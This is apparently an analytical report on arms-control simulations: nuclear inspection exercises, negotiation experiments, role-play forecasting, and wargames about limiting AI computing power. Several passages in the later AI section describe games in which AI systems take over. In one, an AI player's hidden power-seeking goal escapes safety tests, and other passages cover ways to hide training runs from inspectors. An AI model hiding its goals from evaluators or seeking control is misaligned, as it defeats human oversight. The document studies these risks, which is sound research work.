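The hosts' behaviour should be interpreted differently, because the planners supplied their motives. Torland had invited the inspectors, and the Luvanian team reminded it of this whenever the talks got difficult. According to the selection argument, a state as suspicious as the Torland of 2010 would stay out of the treaty, so that round may show how an inspection would run in a country that would never have agreed to one. The round is still useful, because a treaty may outlast the leaders who wanted it.

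The choice of players also limits what these exercises can show. Britain and Norway are allies, and the players on both sides worked for governments that wanted the project to succeed. Both teams in Field Test 34 were American. None of the exercises could reproduce Soviet officials' fears about inspections, and the treaty did not exist because those officials refused them.

Showing that a limit can be verified doesn't always bring a treaty closer. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The United States, which had the advantage in these weapons, replied that such limits could not be verified. In July 1989 Soviet scientists invited a private group of American scientists aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea to measure a real warhead. The Americans' detector, placed close to the launcher, detected the warhead's uranium and plutonium. Instruments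 on a passing Soviet helicopter detected its neutrons but could not identify the type of warhead.

According to Cliff and his co-authors, the experiment had no sequel. The two governments left the missiles out of START, and in 1990 each accepted a ceiling of 880, with annual declarations but no agreed means of checking them. The experiment had partly succeeded in demonstrating verification, but it did not lead to a verified treaty. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that governments refuse treaties mainly because the technology isn't ready.

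Exercises can still help a government decide whether to sign a treaty by showing how much secret information inspections would expose. From Field Test 34, Washington learned roughly how many secrets it would give up at its own plants for each gain in certainty. Exercises can also weaken an objection to a treaty. When the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, many opponents argued that nobody could verify it, and supporters have had a better answer since the exercise in Jordan. But better inspections would not have stopped Russia from revoking its ratification, since Moscow said it did so to match the United States, which has never ratified.

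## Whether simulated negotiations resemble real ones

Moscow's refusals happened during negotiations. Simulated negotiations are much harder to check than simulated inspections, because nobody knows in advance how a negotiation should end. Researchers who want to treat simulated talks as data therefore need real cases to compare them with. Some have used the record of past disarmament talks, and others the decisions that ended real disputes. In 2009 a class in California made an unusually direct comparison possible by negotiating a treaty while the two governments were still negotiating theirs.

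### Disarmament talks in the laboratory

Bonham (1971), in *Simulating international disarmament negotiations*, built an "all-man" simulation, with no computer, to reproduce the main features of disarmament talks. In some of the negotiations, but not others, he induced a strong disagreement about which of two disarmament issues mattered more. Negotiators who disagreed about priorities were more hostile to each other, made fewer concessions, returned the other side's concessions less often and reached fewer major agreements.

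Bonham's negotiators had different priorities, which should have helped them according to the usual account of bargaining. If one side cares most about inspections and the other about the size of the cuts, each can give way on the point it cares less about, and both gain. The negotiators apparently missed such trades or were too annoyed to make them. A designer therefore can't assume that two delegations with different priorities will easily reach a deal.

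Bonham was fairly confident that his results would apply to governments. He compared the simulation with the disarmament negotiations of the 1950s and judged the two largely similar in their goals, background, conditions and processes. He had built the simulation to resemble the talks, so the matching goals and background mainly show that he built it with care. The similar processes are better evidence, because the players produced those themselves. He did not list outcomes, which were presumably less similar. The talks of the 1950s ended without a disarmament treaty, while at least some of Bonham's negotiators reached major agreements.

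Terrence Hopmann and Charles Walcott ran an experiment in which players negotiated over arms control against a tenser or calmer international background. Tension made agreement harder, but detente, a relaxation of relations between rivals, had no consistent effect.

Researchers can hardly separate cause from effect so cleanly in real talks. Rivals who are close to a treaty tend to speak more softly in public, so a calm period may result from progress in the talks rather than cause it. In a laboratory, the researcher decides which groups hear the bad news. Hopmann and several colleagues also analysed the exchanges in real negotiations, including the talks on keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed and the East-West talks on cutting forces in Europe, to see how unequal power affected them. Such work lets researchers check laboratory results against real talks, because they can score a transcript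 and a simulated session for the same things, such as threats and concessions.

Opening a scenario with a border clash probably lowers the chance of a deal, but designers can't count on a thaw to raise it. Players may be so ready to agree in an ordinary session that good news makes little difference. If so, detente might help real governments, which start out less willing, more than it helped the players.

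Researchers can test other parts of a negotiation in the same way. *Reflections on Simulation and Experimentation in the Study of Negotiation* describes a simulation with people and a computer, designed to examine how a mediator's style affects crisis talks. A similar experiment could test Erath's conclusion that a chair helps.

### Reliable, valid, and for what purpose

Researchers tested the realism of the Inter-Nation Simulation, which Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues developed at Northwestern University, more than that of any single experiment. In it, people made decisions for simulated nations and a machine calculated some of the consequences. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, called the project's serious concern with validation one of its great strengths and cited 14 papers on it.

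A simulation is reliable if repeated runs produce similar patterns, and valid if those patterns resemble what happens in the world. If a simulated nation answers a rival's arms build-up with one of its own in nine runs out of ten, but real governments do this only half the time, the pattern is reliable but not valid. An unreliable simulation can hardly be valid, since it has no steady pattern to compare with real events, but a reliable one can be wrong every time, as the Heritage Foundation's AI-run simulations of war over Taiwan may have been.

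Nardin and Cutler (1969), in *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction*, examined both properties in how simulated nations dealt with one another. Patterns are a fairer test of a simulation than events, because simulations of imaginary countries aren't expected to reproduce the timing of real wars. They are also a looser test, because a simulation and the real world can share a pattern, such as answering hostility with hostility, for quite different reasons.

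William Coplin compared the simulation's assumptions with those in scholars' verbal theories of international relations, which is easier than comparing the simulation with real events. Agreement would show that the simulation's builders thought like their colleagues, but both could be mistaken. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, replaced the human decision-makers and extended the simulation into one that ran entirely on a computer. This makes runs easier to repeat, but it removes the people whose decisions might surprise the simulation's author.

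Thorson asked what such a check covers. He divided a simulation into the real system, the representation of it, and the statements that govern how the representation operates. He argued that changing any of these makes a new simulation, although writers often used the name "Inter-Nation Simulation" for the representation alone. By this argument, Bonham's comparison with the 1950s supports his simulation as a model of that decade's talks, but would not support using the same rooms, roles and rules to model a three-sided negotiation with China.

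Validity also depends on what a simulation is for. Thorson took this point from a 1967 paper by Hermann, who warned that a model can serve one purpose fairly well and another very poorly. Guetzkow had wanted simulations to organise research, describe international relations and help officials weigh policies. Thorson distinguished a further use, design, which aims to find new arrangements that would achieve a goal. An exercise that assumes a treaty is in force is a simulation of this kind. Because the treaty does not exist, researchers can check only the parts of the exercise that have real counterparts, such as how delegations behave when they distrust each other.

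### Role-play as a forecast

Prediction is a tougher standard than resemblance. If people in assigned roles make the same decision that the real parties later make, the simulation was useful whether or not its process looked realistic.

Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School has long promoted role-play for this purpose. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) retells an account of high-ranking American officers who acted out the bombing of North Vietnam before it began in earnest. They found that limited bombing would not achieve its military objectives and that any bombing would be worse than none. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, which failed. The account is an example of a role-play predicting an outcome that a government misjudged, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

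*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. Forecasters received a description of a conflict and a list of possible decisions. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, made 99 forecasts, and another 290 people made 207 forecasts by unaided judgement. A further 933 people role-played the parties to the conflicts, which produced 158 forecasts. The role-plays matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the people using unaided judgement 28 per cent.

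As Green described it, one of the six conflicts, over a drug policy, involved no interaction between parties. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left it out and suggested that the game theorists' lead over unaided judgement might be an illusion. Without that case, the game theorists' score fell to 28 per cent, against 27 per cent for unaided judgement and 61 per cent for role-play.

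Other commentators suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better than the ones Green had picked. In response, he added three more, chosen to resemble conflicts that game theorists had written about. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives the results for all eight.

| Conflict | Picking at random | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Students' role-play |
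|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A takeover bid for a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers at a steel company over a new plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
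| An employee and her manager over a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and hospital management over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' forecasts for all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. Using the most common result of each set of role-plays as the forecast was more accurate still, and was right for seven of the eight conflicts. The game theorists' most common forecast was right for three. Before Green presented his work, he and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

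Even experts on the kind of conflict being forecast do poorly when they rely on judgement. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, by Green and Armstrong, 106 forecasts by experts were little better than 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Role-plays should be compared with expert opinion, because that is what a government normally relies on when it ignores a role-play, but expert opinion is an easy standard to beat.

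Part of the explanation is probably that people interpret the same information differently when they are given a role. Green cites an experiment in which researchers gave everyone the same briefing on a legal dispute, but told half of them that they represented the complainant and half that they represented the defendant. The two groups' estimates of a fair judgement diverged. Players representing different countries could be expected to diverge in the same way over a treaty clause, and an analyst who reads the clause without representing a side may miss this.

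Green pointed out most of the tests' weaknesses himself. There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, and about two-thirds of their forecasts took less than 40 minutes, so the comparison is with experts' quick judgments. For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was drawn up after the conflict ended, so it always included the right answer, which no forecaster of a live negotiation can rely on. People who knew the outcome also wrote or checked some of the descriptions, and it is hard to do that without emphasizing the facts that turned out to matter. Green and Armstrong also had a method to recommend, and Green could find no comparison of this kind by anyone else.

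For arms control, the choice of conflicts is a bigger problem. Only one was between governments, and none concerned weapons limits. In that one, the Euphrates dispute, troops were massing on the border, and the possible outcomes were that Iraq declared war, that Iraq bombed Syria's dam, or that Syria released more water. Syria released water, as nine of the ten role-plays and six of the eight game theorists predicted, so role-play had only a slight advantage in the conflict closest to arms control. Role-plays by students unwilling to start a war under any circumstances would have been right every time. The football dispute suggests that the method isn't simply biased towards peace, since the real players went on strike for most of the season and 60 per cent of the role-plays predicted it.

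The eight decisions were also narrow. Each side knew what the dispute was about, and each forecast was a single choice from a short list. A treaty contains hundreds of such choices, and delegations can get new instructions from home between them. Green's results are good evidence that acting out a dispute helps people predict its outcome, but they can't show that a simulated delegation would write the same treaty as a real one.

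### One treaty, written twice

A class at the Monterey Institute finished its simulated successor to START, the Strategic Mutual Arms Reduction Treaty (SMART), in December 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the actual successor, New START, in Prague on 8 April 2010. Comparing the two treaties should show what a careful simulation gets right.

The limits are the least informative part of the comparison, because the two presidents had published the range they were considering in July 2009, before the class met. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) gives that range as 1,500 to 1,675 warheads and 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles, meaning missiles and bombers. Any student could have written a plausible treaty by taking the midpoints, about 1,590 warheads and 800 delivery vehicles. New START allows 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and 800 launchers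 and bombers, deployed or not. Pifer's *New START* (2010) notes how steep a cut this was from the 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles of START, but the midpoint of the published range was already within 3 per cent of the new warhead limit. A simulation that came equally close to that limit would therefore not have shown that it resembled the real negotiations.

*New START before December 5?* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, lists delivery vehicles among the sticking points that threatened to take the real talks into the last hours before START expired. Washington wanted a limit of 1,100 and Moscow fewer than half as many. Those positions were based on the forces each country had or planned to have. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the treaty argued in 2010 that Russia was likely to cut its forces with or without an agreement.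 A student delegation can learn about such plans through research but not through bargaining.

Verification is where the two treaties differ most.

| Issue | The real talks in late 2009 | SMART, December 2009 | New START, April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American monitors at Votkinsk, a Russian missile factory | The United States was losing its monitoring post | Monitoring continues | No permanent monitors |
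| Telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight | Russia objected to having to go on sharing it | No encryption once a missile's development phase is over | Each side shares data on at most five launches a year |
| Finishing date | Both governments aimed for December | Met | Missed by four months |

The students identified the right subjects. Telemetry held up the real delegations, and the loss of Votkinsk was among the complaints that Kyl took to the Senate that November. Both concerned what new missiles Russia was building and how many, which the United States badly wanted to know. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010), the question of how to count Russia's mobile missiles was among the last to be resolved, together with how Russia could count the warheads on American submarines.

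This resemblance is largely due to the teaching. Besides Sokov, who had negotiated for Moscow, the Monterey Institute brought in two American ambassadors, James Goodby and Linton Brooks, and the class spoke by video link to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator in the talks they were simulating. Newspapers had also reported that telemetry was in dispute. A simulation would give stronger evidence about sticking points if the players ran into one that nobody had told them about, as the British and Norwegian teams did over the word "facility".

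On both issues, the students playing the Russians gave the Americans what they wanted, unlike the real Russians. Lewis wrote to the student who had played Gottemoeller that her opponents must have been teddy bears, and asked how she had got them to agree. "Vodka and arm wrestling," she replied. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explained at the time that Russia was building new missiles and the United States was not, so a formally equal rule would have exposed mostly Russian secrets. The American side also faced pressure at home, because some senators would have been furious to lose the data.

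A student in Monterey who gives up telemetry loses nothing, whereas a Russian officer who does so may lose a programme. Sceptics find the same weakness in games played under declared treaties. Bonham's experiment suggests a partial remedy, since negotiators conceded less when given a strong view of which issue mattered most. A Russian team told to treat missile secrecy as its first priority would probably have held out longer. But the outcome would then have depended on how strongly the instruction was worded, and only Moscow knew how strong the wording should have been.

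Simulations sometimes deliberately let players depart from their governments' real positions. At Harvard, Bunn told his students that they need not copy the current positions of the officials they played, as long as they plausibly advanced their country's interests. This suits a class exploring what the three powers could agree on, but the results are a poor forecast of what they will agree on, because governments often hold to positions that an intelligent newcomer would drop.

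The dates differ because the students had to finish by the end of the semester, while the governments could let their deadline pass. The Monterey Institute had scheduled its course to end within days of START's expiry on 5 December. The governments issued a statement on 4 December to bridge the gap, and five days later the Arms Control Association still expected a signing that month. By 18 December, when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Still Waiting on New START* (2009) appeared, it looked increasingly likely that the treaty would not be signed until the new year.

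### Which findings carry over

The laboratory studies and the students' treaty seem to point in different directions because they measure different things. Bonham compared negotiators who had a conflict over priorities with negotiators who had none, and Hopmann and Walcott compared settings. The players in both studies were amateurs who could concede without real consequences, but this doesn't distort the comparisons as long as it affected each group about equally. The Monterey class had no comparison group, so there is no way to separate how the issues, the instructions and the players' lack of anything to lose each shaped its treaty.

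Findings about process are therefore the most likely to be useful in real negotiations, provided that they come from comparisons between groups. For example, a diplomat can use the claim that clashing priorities make negotiators less willing to return concessions, and a researcher can check it against transcripts. The direction of such an effect is more trustworthy than its size, since ten hostile remarks in a simulated hour don't predict how many there would be in Geneva. Comparisons also assume that the unreality of the exercise affects every group equally, which is not always true. Players who don't take the exercise seriously may ignore a simulated crisis that would alarm a foreign ministry.

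Simulations also reproduce real sticking points fairly well. They can show that an issue is contentious and often why, but they are less able to show how contentious. The Monterey students, for instance, resolved two disputes that Moscow settled mostly on its own terms. A simulation can also make an issue look more contentious than it is, as when a gap in the briefing papers leaves a team stuck for three hours on a point the real governments would hand to a technical committee.

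The numbers in a simulated treaty are the least useful part for predicting a real one. They come from briefing papers or public positions, so a match with the real numbers shows that those sources were accurate.

Sponsors most want to know the probability of a deal, but reporting a 90 per cent chance because 18 simulated groups out of 20 reached an agreement would be a mistake, even if role-play predicts well. In Green's tests on eight conflicts, an average of 62 per cent of role-plays ended as the real dispute did, and in the telephone takeover only four in ten did, yet the most common result was right for seven of the eight conflicts. The share of groups that reach a result is thus a guide to which result is likeliest. Reading it as a probability would require a check that results reached by 60 per cent of groups come true about 60 per cent of the time, and eight conflicts are far too few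 for that.

The rate also depends on who takes part. Every player in Monterey had enrolled to negotiate. The comparison with New START is as close as it is because the two governments had also agreed to negotiate. It would be much less close for a treaty that one side refuses to discuss. For such a treaty, a designer can still make refusal a real option, as Bunn did, and record what each team says it would need before agreeing to negotiate.

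## Games about limits on AI computing power

Designers of nuclear games can draw on some sixty years of real treaties. They can copy an inspection clause from one, and they can take a figure from Field Test 34 for how often inspectors can tell a fake warhead from a real one. No two countries have signed a treaty limiting the computing power used for AI, so a designer has to invent nearly all of it. Sceptics can argue that this makes games about AI limits less informative than nuclear games. Supporters can argue that they are more informative, because governments have not yet settled their positions or agreed on a text, and what players discover could still influence both.

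### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Sources disagree about the real situation from which these games start, mainly about what happened when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC noted on its news pages that the White House had not confirmed this.

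The U.S. and Chinese governments' statements after the Washington summit in September largely agree. Both statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. In October, experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were still suggesting what sort of incident should trigger a message.

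When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

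None of this limits computing power. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The closest thing to a compute limit between the two countries is the US export controls on China, which the US tightened on 16 November to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent chips.

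A scenario set in December 2026 could therefore say truthfully that the two countries have an understanding on AI, but players would learn nothing from it about computing power. The name of the talks might also mislead them. The White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), whereas people who propose limits usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far smarter than any person. A player who reads about a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could easily think the talks are about stopping such systems.

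### Why proposals limit chips

Progress in AI comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Computing power is much easier to limit by treaty than algorithms, which researchers can carry in their heads. The chips are expensive and specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and a company needs thousands of them to train a leading model.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence because it believes that misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft measures its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The size of a training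 run is the total number of FLOP it performs.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the authorities monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, developers need no permission.

The upper threshold is low by the standards of existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft would ban repeating either run, although people could still use both models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

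The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 16 would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The cap therefore does not affect small users but makes a secret training run above the Strict Threshold very slow.

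To find the chips, states would trace the supply chain, require owners to report their holdings, monitor electricity use, take reports from whistleblowers and demand inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. Because better algorithms could let developers get around any limit on training, the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this.

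A control team that adopted the draft would have a full text with commentary, which the planners of Torland and Luvania never had. But a single research group wrote it, without an opposing party to object. It is also extremely deep by the standard of Downs and his co-authors, since it would ban the kind of training runs that companies had already carried out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Any two governments that a designer bound to it today would almost certainly be holdouts, in the terms of the selection argument.

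### Which government wants the pause

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, runs tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence. In one of its scenarios, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid such a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Under the agreement, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited sites.

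One participant played in two exercises, one much like Plan A and one called "Optimal China". In the first, the organisers made the American government far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant thought a real one would be. That government led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, the organisers made China the worried and competent player, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Most other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. The AI systems again took over easily.

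The participant explains the result by what each side stood to lose without a deal. If the American government walks away from the talks, it will probably win the race, at some risk that AI takes control, so China is happy to accept almost any agreement that leaves it a share of the future. If China is worried about that risk and the American government isn't, China has nothing comparable to offer. In the exercise, China could not win over even Brazil, a trading partner that was afraid to oppose Washington.

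This account is plausible, but each exercise was played only once, and the two differed in more than which government was willing. The player representing the AI draws its goals from a set that ranges from friendly to hostile. In "Optimal China" the player drew a strong desire for power with some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed it because they checked for flagrant misbehaviour. The exercise also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and one of the people behind it thought a bolder Chinese team could have done better.

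The two exercises are most useful as a warning about phrases like "both governments want a limit". If Washington asked for the limit, Beijing presumably got something in return, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits. If Beijing asked for it, Washington had to be persuaded and would have demanded a lot in return. The backstory of a declared compute limit should include who proposed it and what the other side received, because players will need to know this when one of them considers leaving the agreement.

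### Bargaining in Intelligence Rising

Researchers began developing the game Intelligence Rising in 2018. Teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, that are racing to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. The game does not stipulate an agreement, and teams may negotiate whatever they like. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

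International agreements came up repeatedly in these games, but cooperation was hard and usually required a government to intervene, by nationalising companies in China or partnering with companies in the United States. Even after teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common.

The findings described as "common" are not based on a count. They are the judgements of the three senior facilitators, whose recollections an independent expert drew out with structured questions. Because they draw on 43 games, they are still stronger evidence than any of the nuclear games that ran only once. The facilitators also came to think that an agreement must guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A limit on computing power would not do this by itself.

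One online game shows how a deal can fail. Over six simulated years, the American team brought China, Alphabet and Tencent into a "Singapore Agreement". Washington and Beijing each promised to stop its own company from making AI more capable, and safety research would be public. The agreement had no arbiter and no way for the governments to check each other. It did not bind companies that nobody was playing, so they continued their research. Meanwhile, the Chinese team was secretly building its capacity for cyberattacks. When the Americans asked for a quick second draft, the Chinese player left out a promise not to hack, and the Americans signed without noticing.

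The Americans later agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons, which breached the deal. Alphabet then began openly building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of what human minds can. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States replied with nuclear weapons, and China ended up ruling the world.

Some of this was an unintended result of the rules. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research secretly but had not understood how secret moves worked. The game master wrote afterwards that the company could plausibly have kept its work hidden, and that dice should have decided whether it did. A team won by building the technology safely or by getting far enough ahead in military, cyber or some other kind of power. The rules did not allow everybody to win together, and one of the American players thought this had made the gamble on Alphabet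 easier to accept. China's player had chosen the role because he expected the other participants, who worried about AI safety, to be trusting.

How often teams cheat in this game is therefore a poor guide to how often governments would. The gaps in the Singapore Agreement are better evidence because they do not depend on the game's rules. A real treaty that bound only two governments and their two best-known companies would also leave out every other laboratory.

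Players can limit computing power without any agreement. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. The ruling may be right, but it was an assumption, and it would make a team more cautious about blocking exports again.

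Teams in the *REAIM War Game*, which concerns military AI, can also promise to take or avoid particular actions during the next phase of play. Agreements that last one phase are easy to make and test, but they provide little evidence about limits that have to hold for years.

### A crisis and no agreement

RAND has run the largest published series of games about AGI. In its Day After exercises, all the players act as senior American officials who advise the president on a scripted crisis in which no treaty is in place. Later games typically had ten to 16 players and lasted two hours, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*.

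In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached it and asked the government for support. Players who were most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an entente with Beijing.

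The organisers had not told anyone to want an agreement, so this is some evidence of interest in one. But nobody played China, so players who recommended an entente to their own president couldn't learn whether China would agree to it. The split also shows that the choice depends strongly on players' prior beliefs about AI. A designer who recruited mainly safety researchers would probably see far more support for a deal.

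Other scenarios in the series also begin with a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, which begins with a cyberattack by rogue AI. Черненко reported that members of the US House of Representatives joined a similar exercise in July 2026, in which China used AI to attack American ports, railways and airports while its forces manoeuvred around Taiwan.

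RAND has also built two games about rivalry between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes Tsunami, which explores how national leaders would handle the arrival of AGI amid economic, military and cultural pressures. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, which explores when one competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect that decision. RAND presents what it saw in the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Alvia's team faces much the same choice as Breakwater's players when it considers sabotaging Berland's data centre, and Breakwater closely resembles the version of that game without a limit.

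| Game | What the organisers fixed | What they left to the players |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, similar to Plan A | An American government that is worried, competent and committed to a pause | Whether the pause works |
| AI Futures Project, "Optimal China" | A Chinese government that is worried and competent | Whether anyone else agrees to a pause |
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | A race between governments and companies | Any agreement, and whether to keep it |
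| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | A Chinese crash programme and an American company's claim to have reached AGI | Advice to the American president |
| Tsunami (RAND) | The development and spread of AGI | How national leaders respond |
| Breakwater (RAND) | A US-China race for AGI | Whether to attack the rival's AI industry |

None of these games starts with a compute limit already in force, and nobody appears to have published a game from 2026 that does. The Plan A exercise comes closest, but its agreement results from the character the organisers gave one government. The games therefore provide evidence about how players try to get a compute limit and about crises without one, but hardly any about how rivals behave under one.

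### Verification that nobody has tried

The lack of such games may be partly due to how much the designer would have to make up. Scenario writers can say that a nuclear treaty has "inspections like New START's", and experienced players will know roughly what this means, but no equivalent phrase exists for data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges several limits. It assumes that governments have solved the main technical problems. It does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone detects a violation. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may get in the way sooner than technical ones.

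According to the survey, investigators can detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest facility that could be detected. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would reach the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A site with 1,000 chips, which might escape notice, would take less than two weeks. Tracking chip sales is meant to reveal such a site before it opens, but according to the survey, researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

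Under a limit as low as MIRI's, Alvia's right to an inspection within ten days would be of little use, because Berland's new data centre could finish a forbidden training run and switch to permitted work before inspectors arrived. Inspectors can look for radioactive traces after a nuclear explosion, but Berland could copy a finished model elsewhere and delete the original file. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access to chips. A "right to inspect" is therefore a much weaker premise in a compute game than in a nuclear one.

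The control team also has to decide how likely inspectors are to detect a secret run, and the result of the game may depend on that number. Suppose Berland's team would gain two points from a successful secret run and lose one if caught. Cheating would then raise its score on average if the chance of detection were below two-thirds. A team trying to maximise its average score would cheat if the control team announced a chance of 60 per cent and comply if it announced 70. There seems to be no published rehearsal comparable to Field Test 34 that would help the control team judge which figure is more realistic.

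Limits on research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores possible methods and acknowledges that such work could also guide evaders.

A declared limit also implies domestic arrangements. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a mathematical model of two states that each decide how closely to supervise their own AI industry, then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. It concludes that a government that can't see into its own AI companies can't prove to a rival that it is complying. A scenario stating that "a verified compute limit is in force" therefore also assumes that both countries have registers of computing power, licences for developers and audits of data centres, and that their legislatures voted for them. If the scenario doesn't spell out these arrangements, the American team may spend an hour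 discussing whether it has the authority to enter a private company's building.

### A ceiling that rises by itself

A limit on FLOP weakens much faster than a limit on warheads, because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computing power. A limit of 1,550 warheads allowed the same number in 2026 as in 2011, and more accurate missiles can make each warhead more effective only slowly.

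If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after one year what would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ at the start, and after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴. The two-year figure is roughly twice the size of the DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B runs, which the draft would have banned. A lawful run would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months and gpt-oss-120B after about 18.

The lower threshold also weakens. It is a hundredth of the upper one, so an unmonitored run would match one forbidden today once efficiency had risen a hundredfold, which takes a little over four years at this rate.

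The tripling is an assumption. Progress might slow under a treaty that restricts research, or speed up as AI systems do more of the research themselves. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the same compute achieves after two years | Time until a lawful run matches DeepSeek-R1's | Time until an unmonitored run matches today's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
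| 1.5 times | 2.25 times as much | 41 months | 11.4 years |
| 2 times | 4 times as much | 24 months | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| 5 times | 25 times as much | 10 months | 2.9 years |

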